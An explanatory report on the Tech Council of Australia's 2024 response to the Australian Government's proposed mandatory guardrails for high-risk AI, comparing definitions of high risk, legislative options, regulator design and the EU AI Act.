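# The Tech Council of Australia and the 2024 proposals for mandatory AI guardrails

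## What the government proposed and how the Tech Council responded

In September 2024 the Australian Government proposed ten binding duties for organisations that develop or use artificial intelligence in settings where it could cause serious harm. It called these duties guardrails and asked the public whether to impose them through changes to existing laws, a framework law for existing laws to draw on, or a new AI act. The Tech Council of Australia, the peak body for the country's technology industry, welcomed the proposal and supported mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI. It later opposed a new overarching AI act and a single AI regulator. This was consistent with supporting mandatory safeguards, because a parliament can make duties binding without passing a standalone act.

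### The Council and its members

The Tech Council of Australia grew out of StartupAUS, a body for start-ups, in 2021. According to the Council's *About Us*, its 25 founding members included the Australian software companies Atlassian and Canva, the local arms of Google and Microsoft, and venture capital funds such as Blackbird and Square Peg. By mid-2024 it had over 160 members, according to its *Strengthening board to drive towards 1.2 million jobs by 2030* (2024). The Council aims for at least half its members to be Australian. It promises each member company a part in drafting submissions and a vote on its positions on key issues, according to its *Our Members*.

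Google and Microsoft build general-purpose models, which people can use or adapt for many purposes, while many smaller technology companies build products on models that others trained. A rule that moves compliance work from one group to the other could suit some Tech Council members and burden others.

Damian Kassabgi became the Council's chief executive on 11 June 2024, three months before the government published its proposals. The Tech Council of Australia (2024) announced that he had held senior roles at Afterpay, Uber and Google and had worked in the offices of two prime ministers. Robyn Denholm, who also chaired the carmaker Tesla, was the Council's chair throughout the consultation. The Council made its 2023 statements on AI under its first chief executive, Kate Pounder, in response to an earlier government document, so they are poor evidence of what it thought of the 2024 proposals.

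### From discussion paper to proposals paper

The government began with a discussion paper in June 2023. In its interim response of January 2024, it reported a broad consensus that voluntary commitments from companies were not enough to prevent harm. It also wanted to leave alone low-risk uses such as planning parcel deliveries or monitoring the weather. A temporary expert group then advised on binding options. On 5 September 2024, the government released its proposals paper, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024).

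The department argued that new rules were needed because existing law had two gaps. Many Australian statutes put duties on the businesses that use AI but few on the companies that build it. Many also take effect only after someone has been harmed, but the department wanted duties that apply before a system reaches the market.

In *Press conference on AI guardrails policy*, Ed Husic, then Minister for Industry and Science, gave the public four weeks to comment. He also cited the Council's research on the value of generative AI, which he put at up to A$115 billion "between now and 2030". The government's media release, reprinted in Scimex's *Expert Reaction*, cited the same research but gave a far larger figure of A$45 billion to A$115 billion *per year* by 2030. Either way, the Council had supplied part of the economic case for the policy it was about to comment on.

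### The ten guardrails

The guardrails would apply to developers and deployers of high-risk AI. A developer designs, builds, trains, adapts or combines AI models and applications. A deployer supplies or uses an AI system to provide a product or service. One company can be both. End users would have no new duties. Six principles would determine which uses count as high-risk, and the government also proposed to cover every general-purpose model.

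The Department of Industry, Science and Resources wanted each duty to fall on whoever could best control the risk. That depends on who can see the training data and who can change the system. A company that uses a model through the developer's API can change little about the model itself, whereas a company that downloads an open-source model can modify it extensively. The department asked respondents how much a deployer should be able to adapt a model before the law treats the deployer as a developer.

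**Accountability and risk management (guardrails 1 and 2).** Every developer and deployer would have to publish an accountability process covering its governance policies, staff roles, training and plan for complying with the law. Each would also need a risk management process that runs for the life of the system. The developer of a general-purpose model would have to deal with flaws in the model, such as bias or security holes, and with its clients' foreseeable uses of it. A deployer would follow the developer's instructions and manage the risks of its own use. Some risks might be severe enough that an organisation should reconsider whether to deploy the system.

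Guardrails 3 and 4 covered data and testing. Developers would have to check the quality of their training data, record where it came from, obtain it legally, disclose its sources and store it securely. Deployers would be responsible only for data they add. Before release, developers would have to test a model against measurable standards that suit its purpose. The department gave the example of measuring a facial recognition system's accuracy across different social groups. Developers of general-purpose models would also have to run adversarial tests, in which testers try to draw out dangerous capabilities. After release, deployers would monitor the system for new risks, and developers would refine it based on deployers' reports.

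Guardrails 5 to 8 cover human oversight and transparency. Developers would have to build systems that people can understand, oversee and interrupt, and deployers would have to give the people in charge the skills to do so. The department accepted that real-time human involvement is sometimes impractical and can even make a system less reliable. In those cases, a person would have to be able to review the output afterwards and reverse a decision. Deployers would have to tell people when AI makes or informs a decision about them and when they are interacting with an AI system. Labelling AI-generated content would require only "best efforts", because watermarking and similar techniques are still immature.

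Guardrail 7 is the only duty that the department assigned to deployers alone. They would need an internal process for people to complain about an AI system or contest its decisions. Guardrail 8 would require developers to explain a system's data sources, capabilities and limits to deployers, with protection for trade secrets, and would require deployers to report serious failures to developers.

**Records and conformity assessment (guardrails 9 and 10).** Developers would keep technical records of design, data, training and testing, and deployers would keep records of use. Both would have to give these records to authorities on request. An organisation training a large state-of-the-art model with potentially dangerous capabilities would also have to disclose the training run to the government. The department acknowledged that record-keeping can be a heavy burden for small firms and suggested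 simpler paperwork for them.

Guardrail 10 would have the most legal force, because it would make compliance with the other nine a condition of entering the market. A developer would need a conformity assessment, a formal check against the guardrails, before releasing a high-risk system. Organisations would repeat the assessment periodically and after retraining or any other change that significantly affects compliance. The department did not decide who would carry out the assessments, but listed developers themselves, third parties, and government bodies or regulators as options. The cost to industry would depend heavily on which was chosen.

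### The voluntary standard released the same day

The government published a second list of ten guardrails on 5 September, in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024). The standard is guidance that any organisation can use at any level of risk, with no penalty for ignoring it. Its first nine guardrails closely match the proposed mandatory ones. The tenth is for organisations to engage with the people their systems affect, with attention to safety, diversity, inclusion and fairness, whereas the tenth mandatory guardrail is conformity assessment.

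A company that followed the whole voluntary standard would have done much of the groundwork for the mandatory regime without having certified a system. Husic presented the standard as a way to close the gap between what businesses intended and what they did. About 80 per cent of businesses believed they were handling AI well, but fewer than a third followed best practice. In October 2025, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources issued a simpler successor, the *Guidance for AI Adoption*, which has six practices.

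### Three ways to make the guardrails law

The proposals paper set out three legal options. They differ mainly in who would enforce the guardrails and whether the law could reach developers.

Under **Option 1 (domain-specific)**, each agency would review its own laws and add any missing guardrails. Existing regulators would enforce them with their existing powers. Businesses already know these laws, and the government could proceed step by step. But duties that apply before an AI system is released would be possible only where a sector's law already allows them, as medical device law does.

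**Option 2 (framework).** Parliament would pass one law containing common definitions, a common threshold for high risk and the guardrails. Those provisions would have no force until parliament or regulators amended other laws to refer to them. Existing regulators would again enforce the rules. The definitions would be consistent across the economy, but the gaps in the underlying laws would remain, including their limited coverage of developers.

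**Option 3 (whole-of-economy).** A new AI act would contain the definitions, the guardrails and the power to enforce them, and would bind developers directly. An independent AI regulator would oversee it. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources said this could be a new body or an existing one with wider powers. The act would not apply where sector laws already met its standard, an approach modelled on a bill then before the Canadian parliament.

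### The Council's first response

On the day of the launch, the Council welcomed the government's progress in a briefing for members, *TCA Summary*, and backed both the voluntary standard and the plan to make safeguards mandatory for high-risk AI. It approved of the risk-based approach, the consistency between the two lists and the range of legal options. Kassabgi made the same points in a public statement, which Jones printed in full in *Neural Notes*, a column for the business site SmartCompany. Kassabgi added that Australian rules should work alongside those of other countries and should not stifle a technology that could help create up to 200,000 jobs by 2030.

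In September, the Council showed a preference among the legal options but did not reject an AI act. Kassabgi supported options that "leverage the expertise of existing, well-established regulators" within a clear and coordinated regime. That wording fits options 1 and 2 most easily, since both leave enforcement with existing regulators. It does not exclude option 3, under which those regulators would keep their roles and one of them might also administer the new act.

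The Tech Council of Australia's reservations were about how the scheme would run. It told members that there were open questions about the high-risk principles, the thresholds and how they would apply to organisations. One was whether a company or someone else would decide if the company's system was high-risk. The Council also asked how enforcement and compliance would work for organisations using AI models in high-risk settings.

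These were fair questions, and the government had no answers yet. When a reporter asked Husic, the Minister for Industry and Science, about fines, he replied that enforcement was a matter for the consultation, but insisted that some enforceable framework was necessary. The proposals paper was also incomplete on thresholds. It described what an organisation should consider when deciding whether a system was high-risk, and gave worked examples such as automated CV screening (high-risk) and software that pre-fills payroll data (unlikely to be high-risk), but it did not provide for anyone to confirm the organisation's decision.

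Other companies in Jones's column spoke more openly about penalties. An executive at the software firm Pega wanted penalties for organisations that ignored the rules, and the founder of the compliance start-up KomplyAi said some enterprises had resisted change because there was no "stick". Both firms sell products that help clients govern AI or automate decisions, so strict rules may suit them better than they suit the Council's wider membership.

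### Members' views and the October submission

The Council then had four weeks to prepare a formal position. It held online briefings on 6 and 9 September, which the Tech Council of Australia's *New Government AI announcements progressing safe and responsible AI* (2024) described as information sessions only. It left the detailed work to its Data and AI Working Group, calling a meeting for 10 September to collect feedback on the proposals paper. Members outside the group could join the meeting or send comments separately. The Council planned to lodge a submission for the close of consultation on 4 October.

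4 October is best treated as the target the Tech Council gave its members, since the closing date does not establish when it lodged its submission. At least one other national body was late, as the Law Council of Australia's *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-risk Settings* (2024) has a submission date of 9 October.

Counts of the submissions also vary, mostly because some include all those the government received and others only those it published. Swan (2024) reported on 16 October that the government had received 300, which overwhelmingly supported action on high-risk AI but were divided over the approach. In *Taking responsibility*, Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis (2024) of the law firm MinterEllison put the number on the public record at 275 as of 17 October. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources states in *Published responses* that "over 300" were received and that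 most respondents agreed to publication. Technical problems during the consultation may have kept a few more off the site.

The Council went on to oppose a new overarching AI act and a single AI regulator. Both objections are to option 3, and neither rules out binding duties for high-risk AI under amended sector laws or a framework law. The objections are also separate, since Parliament could pass an AI act and leave several agencies to enforce it. In the government's version of option 3, the new regulator would have worked alongside existing regulators and covered the gaps between them.

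## How high-risk AI should be defined

The guardrails would apply to a company only if its AI counted as high-risk, so the definition would determine how many businesses had to comply. The government proposed to judge most systems by their intended and foreseeable uses. It treated general-purpose models separately because no one can foresee everything people will do with them.

In its September briefing, the Council questioned how the thresholds would work but did not propose its own definition. The full text of its October submission was not accessible, and Swan (2024), in *Time-Consuming and Costly*, quotes it only on legislation and regulators. The briefing is therefore the best evidence of the Council's views on the definition.

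### The six principles

An organisation assessing a system by its use would have to consider six principles together. Five of them describe harms:

- unjustified harm to a person's rights under Australian human rights law or Australia's international obligations
- harm to a person's physical or mental health or safety
- adverse legal effects, defamation or "similarly significant effects" on a person
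- harm to groups of people or to the collective rights of cultural groups
- harm to the wider economy, society, environment or rule of law.

The sixth principle is the severity and extent of those harms.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources referred to international obligations because Australia has no national human rights charter, and its federal human rights statutes deal mostly with discrimination. The words "without justification" allow restrictions that serve a legitimate aim, such as public safety, and are proportionate to it. On health, the department cited an AI-driven pulse oximeter that overestimated blood oxygen in patients with darker skin, which led doctors to undertreat them. Legal effects include decisions about housing, finance and essential services, especially where people cannot opt out of the system. The principle on society is the broadest and covers election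 deepfakes, large-scale scams and badly designed software for environmental approvals.

An organisation could judge the severity of a harm by considering who would suffer it, how many people it would affect, how bad and how likely it would be, and how well the organisation's safeguards work. Facial recognition need not be high-risk when it unlocks a personal phone, but it might be if an agency used it to decide who receives a government service.

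### Where the threshold lies and who applies it

The principles list what to consider but do not specify how much harm makes a system high-risk. The Council raised this concern about thresholds, and the University of Sydney's *Response to proposed mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* expanded on it. The university, which develops and deploys AI itself, accepted that the five harms were the right ones but said organisations would struggle to apply the principle on severity, even with case studies. It wanted standard tools for assessing whether a harm is reversible, whether it is local or systemic, how many people it affects and whether the system is for internal or public use.

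The university also asked whether organisations should assess risk before or after they add safeguards. The department's guidance on severity implies that they should do it after, since it takes the effectiveness of safeguards into account. That could be circular, because a company might test its software for bias, conclude that the remaining risk was low, and escape the legal duty to test. Assessing risk before safeguards are added would avoid this problem but make more systems subject to the rules.

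A second respondent, the Human Technology Institute, wanted to change the principles themselves. The institute is a research centre at the University of Technology Sydney, and its co-director Edward Santow sat on the expert group that advised the government. Its *Submission to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources* (2024) proposed a risk matrix that would weigh possible harms against public benefits. The institute and the University of Sydney also wanted the severity principle to mention likelihood. The department had mentioned it only in its explanation of the principle, whereas a court would start with the principle itself.

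The university found the phrase "similarly significant effects" unclear, while the institute wanted to keep it because European data protection law uses the same words. European guidance already gives examples, such as the automatic refusal of credit. Keeping the phrase would give Australian businesses some existing interpretation to work from, though Australian courts would not have to follow it.

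The Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, argued in *Regulating AI in high-risk settings* (2024) that regulators should compare AI with what would happen without it. A self-driving car should be compared with a competent human driver rather than with a world without road deaths. A diagnostic tool that makes mistakes could still improve care in a rural town that cannot recruit enough doctors. On this view, a system could pose a serious risk and still be safer than the alternative, and heavy regulation might keep the worse option in place.

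The Council had also asked who would make the assessment. The Human Technology Institute gave the most developed answer, proposing that companies assess themselves first and then be able to ask a regulator or other independent body to confirm or change the result. Review could be compulsory for some uses, such as weapons. The institute pointed out that honest companies will make mistakes, either missing duties that apply or paying to meet duties that do not. Review would give the Council's members the certainty they lacked, although the reviewing body would need the staff and expertise to do it.

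### Principles or a list

The main alternative was a fixed list of high-risk uses, as in the European Union's AI Act, which applies across sectors. The Act's list includes uses in biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, the courts and elections. The Act also classifies AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in certain products.

Being on the list does not always settle the matter. As the Department of Industry, Science and Resources explained, the EU exempts a listed system that does only one of these things:

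- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work a person has already completed
- detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human assessment
- prepares material for a later assessment.

A system that profiles individuals, for example by their work performance, health or behaviour, stays high-risk regardless.

The Human Technology Institute opposed relying on a list alone. It argued that software that manages a hospital's stationery would count as high-risk if the list covered all of healthcare, while a supermarket tool that matches shoppers' faces to their social media profiles might be left out because supermarkets seem harmless. These are good arguments against a list of sectors, but the EU's list is made up of uses. Its healthcare entry concerns access to services, so it would not cover the stationery software, and its biometrics entry would probably cover the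 supermarket tool.

The objection that lists go out of date is harder to answer. The University of Sydney feared that new forms of digital manipulation could fall outside a rigid list, and the Productivity Commission warned that an incomplete list gives false certainty. The university also thought that some entries set too low a threshold for high risk, because tools for evaluating learning outcomes would become routine in education.

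In its *Submission to the proposal for mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024), the think tank Per Capita, by contrast, wanted the government to specify high-risk activities in a list. The Council's briefing noted that the government was considering a list but expressed no preference.

In practice the two approaches overlap. The university and the commission both wanted principles supported by examples that are kept up to date, and the institute would count a listed use as one factor in its matrix. The remaining difference is the examples' legal force. A business could rely on a list in an act, whereas examples in guidance would only help it make its own judgement.

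### Illustration: a CV-screening tool

Suppose a retailer receives 2,000 applications for 50 jobs. It buys a tool that scores every CV and rejects the 1,500 lowest-scoring ones without anyone reading them.

Under the Australian principles, the retailer would first consider rights. A tool trained on past hiring decisions could learn to mark down women or members of an ethnic group, harming both the individuals and the groups. Health and safety would matter less. Losing the chance of a job could be a significant effect, and the department mentioned recruitment without human intervention as a possible example. The effect on society would be small if one retailer used the tool but larger if many employers did. In assessing severity, the retailer would consider that 1,500 people would lose an opportunity and might never learn why. It should conclude that the tool is high-risk, as the department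 did for software that determines a person's suitability for a job.

The retailer would reach the same answer faster with the EU list, because the list includes recruitment. It would still check the exemptions, but none covers a tool that rejects applicants by itself. The two tests can produce different results when the tool is changed in smaller ways.

| What the tool does | Australian principles | EU list |
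|---|---|---|
| Rejects applicants automatically | High-risk, on the department's own example | High-risk, because recruitment is listed |
| Ranks applicants for a recruiter who reads every CV | Depends on the likely harm and on how closely the recruiter follows the ranking | High-risk if the ranking profiles applicants, which it probably does |
| Copies names and qualifications into a spreadsheet | Probably not high-risk, because it has little effect on anyone's chances | Listed, but probably exempt as a narrow procedural task |

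The EU test is more certain for the ranking tool, which two careful companies could classify differently under the Australian principles. But companies must still judge whether an exemption applies. If recruiters began using the spreadsheet to filter people out, the software might no longer be doing the kind of narrow procedural task that is exempt.

The Productivity Commission's baseline would complicate the Australian assessment further. If the retailer's human recruiters were more biased than the tool, using it could reduce the expected harm. To show this, the retailer would need good evidence of how its staff had treated past applicants. Even a tool that was fairer on average could be worse for a particular group, and the principle on group harm would require the retailer to consider this.

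### General-purpose AI

The government proposed to apply the guardrails to all general-purpose models, whatever their use. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources reasoned that by the time a particular harm is foreseeable, it may be too late to prevent it. Yet it also described this category as covering only "advanced, highly-capable" models. A small model that a start-up has adapted to draft emails and summarise documents could be general-purpose but far from the most capable, so it is unclear whether the guardrails would apply to it.

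The department asked whether a technical threshold would work better. One possibility was a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) used to train a model. Another was advice from a scientific panel. The EU imposes some duties on every general-purpose model and more on those that pose "systemic risk" because of their capabilities and reach. Canada's bill would have imposed duties on all general-purpose models.

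The University of Sydney opposed covering every model, saying that a blanket rule would discourage local innovation because organisations in Australia commonly adapt models from overseas. It preferred to look at how a model is used. For example, it thought its own policy chatbot could be high-risk if released unchanged to students, but not if used by policy staff who understood its limits. It also asked whether the rule would cover only the models or every system built on them. Covering those systems would bring in far more companies, including ordinary businesses that use a chatbot for office work.

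The Financial Services Council (FSC) likewise wanted the guardrails to depend on how AI is used rather than on the model. The Productivity Commission would have waited for real risks to emerge, arguing that rules based on speculative harms would be either ineffective or too broad. The Human Technology Institute had not reached a conclusion.

A definition based only on use suits the university's chatbot, but it overlooks the developer's role. A hospital or bank can assess what it does with a model, but it often cannot test the model for dangerous capabilities before release, which only the developer can do reliably. The EU's second tier addresses this by placing extra duties on developers of the models with the most serious potential effects. A threshold based on computation alone would be easy to check, but the University of Sydney doubted that it would capture risk and wanted experts to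 keep reviewing the indicators.

The Council's September briefing did not mention general-purpose AI. The answer to the university's question would greatly affect Council members that build products on other companies' models.

### Dividing the work between developers and deployers

Once a system counts as high-risk, someone has to decide which company carries each duty. The Council's briefing took no position on this.

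The University of Sydney supported the government's division of responsibility because it thought that making deployers responsible would encourage them to use their buying power to demand safer products. The Human Technology Institute wanted more detail, especially on testing. Under its approach, developers would test a system for the settings they designed it for, and deployers could rely on the results if they kept to the developer's terms of use. A deployer that significantly changed the model or used it for something else would have to run its own tests. The retailer could therefore rely on the vendor's tests when screening job applicants, but would have to run its own before using the tool to decide which existing staff to promote.

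The institute proposed that deployers make reasonable efforts to check for themselves that a developer obtained its data lawfully, and that developers give deployers enough information to do so. It cited the Australian Federal Police's use of a facial recognition tool from the American company Clearview AI. The Information Commissioner found that Clearview had breached privacy law by collecting people's images without consent, and that the police had also breached it by using the tool.

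Under the EU AI Act, a deployer takes on a developer's responsibilities if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or offers it under its own name. A similar Australian rule would matter most to smaller technology companies that adapt another firm's model and sell the result under their own brand. They would take on the developer's duties, possibly without having seen the original training data.

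## Why the Tech Council opposed a standalone AI act

In its October 2024 submission, the Council opposed a new overarching AI act and a single AI regulator. The two sentences of its reasoning that Swan quoted in *The Sydney Morning Herald* on 16 October both concern the regulator. The Council thought a new regulator would take too much time and money. It also expected that other agencies would then do less to build their own skills in digital regulation, leaving expertise in silos and the whole system less able to adapt.

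The Council had explained its objections to an AI act at greater length in 2023, in submissions to a federal consultation and a New South Wales parliamentary inquiry. Those submissions contain much of its reasoning, although they predate the three legal options.

### Which option the Council preferred

Swan's quotations do not show which option the Tech Council of Australia preferred. In its September briefing, the Council had favoured relying on established regulators, provided they were well coordinated. That position fits options 1 and 2 best. Option 2 would build in more coordination, because every regulator would start from the same definitions and guardrails. But adding a coordinating body to option 1 could also have met the Council's condition, and that is closer to what it recommended in 2023.

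At that time the Council wanted a temporary or permanent panel of technical, legal, academic and industry experts to help each regulator work out how its existing laws apply to AI, according to InnovationAus' *Tech Council balks at EU-style AI Act*. The article is undated, but it almost certainly describes the Council's federal submission, because its quotations match the Council's October 2023 submission in New South Wales almost word for word, and the Department of Industry, Science and Resources dates the federal submission to August 2023.

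### Whether existing laws are enough

The Tech Council of Australia's main argument in 2023 was that Australian law already covers AI. Its *Inquiry into artificial intelligence (AI) in New South Wales* (2023) called the idea that AI is unregulated a "myth". Privacy, discrimination, consumer, workplace safety and copyright laws apply whatever technology a business uses. Specialist regulators, such as the Therapeutic Goods Administration for medical products, cover many of the riskier uses.

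The Council thought a single act covering all AI tools would be a poor fit, because a tool for internal office work carries different risks from one used in policing or surgery. It compared AI with manufacturing, for which Australia has no single act because factories make very different products for very different settings.

One weakness of the comparison is that product safety rules can apply to the company that makes a product, whereas few Australian laws apply to the company that builds an AI model. The consumer group CHOICE also pointed out in *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* (2024) that Australia has passed acts for particular technologies and industries, such as the Gene Technology Act 2000 and the Civil Aviation Act 1988. Gene technology, like AI, is used in several industries, though far fewer than AI is.

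The Council did not claim that existing law was complete. It told the New South Wales inquiry that:

- regulators had not made clear how their laws apply to AI or how they would enforce them
- the law needed to clarify who in the supply chain is responsible for a high-risk system
- privacy and copyright laws were out of date
- Australia had no model for coordinating AI policy across regulators.

The Council proposed guidance from regulators and targeted reform where there were "genuine gaps". Guidance would help with the first problem, but it cannot create a duty that a statute does not contain. The Council accepted the need for rules even then. Its chief executive at the time, Kate Pounder, called fit-for-purpose regulation essential in *Tech Council welcomes discussion on safe and responsible AI*.

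### Added complexity and lost investment

The Council warned in both 2023 submissions that adding AI-specific rules to technology-neutral laws could cause complexity and confusion. It said that these rules, combined with tighter rules in areas such as copyright, could drive investment and capability out of the state (in the New South Wales submission) or offshore (in the federal one). The Council did not predict in either submission that an AI act alone would have this effect.

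The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial services, shared the concern about complexity. In *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024), it supported binding guardrails but found that they overlapped with existing duties on accountability, risk management and complaints. It also thought a new regulator would make it harder for organisations to understand how the different regimes apply.

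The Department of Industry, Science and Resources planned to avoid this under option 3 by exempting sectors whose own laws were already strict enough. CHOICE also thought that a well-designed act would simplify the law by putting the rules in one place. Both results depend on careful drafting, since agencies would first have to map the overlaps and agree on the exemptions.

The simplest option also depends on the business. A lender that deals mainly with ASIC might prefer amendments to the laws it already knows. A software company that sells to banks, hospitals and schools could face three versions of the guardrails under option 1, and the department expected that option to raise costs for organisations working across sectors. Many of the Council's members sell software to a wide range of customers, so some might find a single act easier to follow.

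The warning about investment is a prediction. The Council told the New South Wales inquiry that Australia attracted only 0.3 per cent of the world's venture capital, but that figure covers 2017 to 2021, when Australia had no AI act. It shows that the country started from a weak position but doesn't show how investors would react to new rules.

Science & Technology Australia, a peak body representing 138 scientific and technology organisations, made the opposite prediction in its *Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* (2024). It argued that an act would help industry by making its obligations certain, but offered no more evidence for this than the Council did for its prediction of an exodus.

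The Actuaries Institute objected to the guardrails on different grounds. It wanted each safeguard to match the risk in a given situation, instead of one set for a broad and vaguely defined category. It thought the government's risk framework would cause more trouble under option 3 than under the other two. Its position was close to the Council's "one-size-fits-all" complaint. The government intended the guardrails to vary with a system's risks and each company's role, but it had not yet explained how an act would achieve this.

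### The case against a single regulator

The Council's 2024 arguments about silos and lost capability closely follow those in its 2023 submission to New South Wales, but its complaint about time and cost was new.

Several existing regulators shared the Tech Council's concerns. The Digital Platform Regulators Forum, which brings together the competition, communications, online safety and privacy regulators, preferred option 2, a framework, and saw "significant practical challenges" in an AI-specific act (DP-REG, 2024). Cropp and Panichi (2024) reported in *Australian regulators, corporates warn against adoption of standalone AI law* that the forum feared new laws would cut across the established boundaries between its members. The privacy regulator's submission, OAIC's *DISR proposals paper for introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings*, also favoured a framework and warned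 that an AI regulator could cause duplication and confusion.

The department agreed that finding or creating a regulator would take time and resources, but it expected option 1 to take longer than an economy-wide law to cover the whole economy, because each agency would have to review its own legislation and then seek amendments. Option 2 would require several agencies to coordinate their reforms. The Council is right that a new regulator has a set-up cost, but the alternatives are not necessarily cheaper or faster overall. The department's analysis of the options contains no cost estimates, and giving the job to an existing regulator would avoid some of the expense.

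**Expertise.** The Council expected a specialist agency to draw skills away from other regulators, while the department expected it to develop skills that the others could use. Both are plausible. ASIC thought existing regulators' knowledge of their industries might be used less effectively under option 3, and it had substantial knowledge of its own, having recently reviewed more than 600 AI and advanced data models at 23 financial firms. But DP-REG said existing regulators needed better technical skills, and the department warned that some might lack the resources or the will to make AI a priority.

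The expert panel that the Council itself proposed in 2023 would also have concentrated some expertise in one place. The main difference is that the panel would have advised regulators and had no enforcement powers.

DP-REG pointed out that people may not know when a company has used AI to make a decision, so they may not know that they can complain to an AI regulator. Guardrail 6 would reduce this problem by requiring deployers to tell them. CHOICE argued that people would be just as confused if their rights differed from sector to sector. It proposed a digital ombudsman to receive complaints and pass them to the right agency, while DP-REG wanted regulators to coordinate complaint handling themselves. Either approach could work with or without an AI act.

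DP-REG also feared that an AI-specific act would fall behind the technology. Science & Technology Australia suggested putting the principles in the act and the list of high-risk uses in a legislative instrument, which the government could update more easily. The framework law that DP-REG preferred would also need to define AI and high risk, so it could go out of date in the same way.

Supporters of economy-wide rules did not all want the same regulator. CHOICE proposed an AI commissioner who could make rules and seek civil and criminal penalties. In its *Proposals paper for introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high risk settings*, the communications consumer network ACCAN asked for a baseline across the economy, with sector rules where needed and an independent regulator to enforce it.

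Science & Technology Australia wanted an AI agency that would regulate the industry and also promote research and investment. Combining those roles would give small businesses a single point of contact, but could make the agency reluctant to act against companies it was trying to help.

### The EU AI Act as a model

The Council told the federal government in 2023 that an act like the EU's was the wrong approach for Australia. It opposed "wide-scale blanket bans or moratoria", InnovationAus reported, and wanted regulators to focus on higher-risk uses such as facial recognition and public-facing government services. The EU Act bans some uses outright, including emotion recognition in workplaces and AI designed to manipulate people.

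In its New South Wales submission, the Tech Council of Australia cited the EU Act, along with British and Singaporean frameworks, as an example of the risk-based approach it supported. But it objected to the EU Act's bans and to putting the rules in a single act.

Option 3 was milder than the EU Act. The ten guardrails contained no bans, although the government asked whether to add some and CHOICE wanted to prohibit facial recognition and social scoring. The Canadian bill that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources used as its model left AI in medical devices to existing law. The Council's 2023 criticism of bans therefore does not apply to option 3 as proposed, but its criticism of overlapping laws does.

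Other countries' approaches to AI regulation changed after the Council first compared them. In 2023 the Council cited the United Kingdom as a country that supported its existing regulators with expert advice and coordination. In July 2024, a new British government announced plans to legislate for developers of the most powerful AI models. Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025, which weakened the department's argument that an Australian act would fit well with Canadian and European law.

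The EU kept its Act but delayed the duties for high-risk AI. The duties for listed uses, including credit scoring, were due to start in August 2026. They will now start on 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products will start on 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The delay supports the Council's view that a cross-sector regime takes a long time to set up, since the EU needed longer than planned even after passing its law. But it provides little evidence about whether the duties are too costly or deter investment, because most had not begun to apply. It also does not show that amending a series of sector laws would have been quicker. The amendment that postponed the duties also banned AI apps that create fake nude images, so an AI-specific law can be updated, though this one needed new legislation.

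### Illustration: an AI credit score

Suppose a software company sells a model that scores people's creditworthiness. A bank uses it to assess loan applicants, and a phone company uses it to decide who can get a handset on a monthly plan. Both later find that the model gives unfairly low scores to people from certain suburbs. ASIC gave AI credit scoring as an example of high-risk use because it can discriminate against people and exclude them from finance.

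Under option 1, the government would add any missing guardrails to credit law, and ASIC would enforce them against the bank. The bank already has to act efficiently, honestly and fairly, manage its risks and belong to an external complaints scheme, so the main addition might be a duty to test the model. The phone company would follow whatever rules its own sector adopted, which could differ from the bank's or come years later. The software company might have no direct duty. The bank would remain responsible for licensed functions it outsourced, so it would have a reason to demand test results from the supplier. A small lender might struggle to get them from a large supplier.

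Option 2 would give both sectors the same definition of high risk and the same testing duty once parliament or the regulators had linked each sector's laws to the framework. The bank and the phone company could still face different penalties for the same failure, because each regulator would use its existing powers. The rules would not apply to the software company unless one of the linked laws covered it.

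Under option 3, the software company would have to test the model and certify its compliance before selling it. A single assessment could then serve both customers. An AI regulator would enforce the software company's duties, while ASIC would continue to enforce credit law against the bank. But a rejected loan applicant might have a right to complain under both regimes.

The two regimes could also set different standards. ASIC noted that the guardrail on informing people about AI requires only "best efforts", while the existing ban on false or misleading statements is stricter. ASIC did not want the guardrails to weaken that ban. The department's plan to let stronger sector laws prevail would address this if the drafting was clear.

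| | Who makes the rules | Who enforces them | Main overlap | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | Parliament and agencies, sector by sector | ASIC for the bank, the communications regulator for the phone company | A supplier's customers may need different evidence for each sector | The software company, and any sector that has not acted |
| Option 2 | Parliament sets common rules, which sector laws adopt | The same sector regulators | Several regulators apply the same rules | The software company, and any sector law not yet linked |
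| Option 3 | Parliament, in one act | An AI regulator, alongside the sector regulators | Complaints and disclosure, unless exemptions remove it | Few within Australia, if the act covers all developers |

ASIC preferred options 1 and 2, and thought option 2 was more likely to produce consistent rules. It conceded that option 3 would probably close the gaps in coverage. None of the three would work for an overseas software company unless the law could reach it, and ASIC raised this as a problem for the government to solve whichever option it chose.

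### Who stood to gain

The credit example also shows why commercial interests matter. Google and Microsoft could face fewer direct duties under options 1 and 2 than under option 3 because they develop general-purpose models. Microsoft also co-produced the research behind the Council's forecast of what generative AI could add to the economy. Members that only use other companies' models have a different interest because they may be held responsible for systems they cannot inspect.

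Many large companies made similar arguments themselves. According to McGuire's *Australian AI Act* (2024), National Australia Bank, Amazon and Council member Atlassian asked the government to focus on specific high-risk uses and avoid broad new laws.

Industry groups disagreed about how much legislation they would accept. The FSC, which represents financial services firms, supported option 2, the framework law, if it had few prescriptive rules and left ample room for self-regulation. The financial markets association AFMA saw no need for AI-specific legislation, which would rule out a framework law as well as an act.

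Other respondents had interests too. A new AI regulator might take work from the agencies that argued against one. The Australian Academy of Science supported option 3 in its *Submission—AI guardrails in high-risk settings* (2024) and also asked for a national investment strategy for AI. The MEAA, the union for journalists and performers, endorsed an economy-wide act partly because it wanted to stop AI companies from using its members' work.

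These interests are a reason to check the Tech Council's arguments, but they do not make the arguments wrong. The Law Council of Australia, which represents the legal profession, also opposed a comprehensive AI act in its response to the 2023 discussion paper, *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*. It said a voluntary code would not be enough, and wanted parliament to expand existing laws and pass targeted new ones where necessary.

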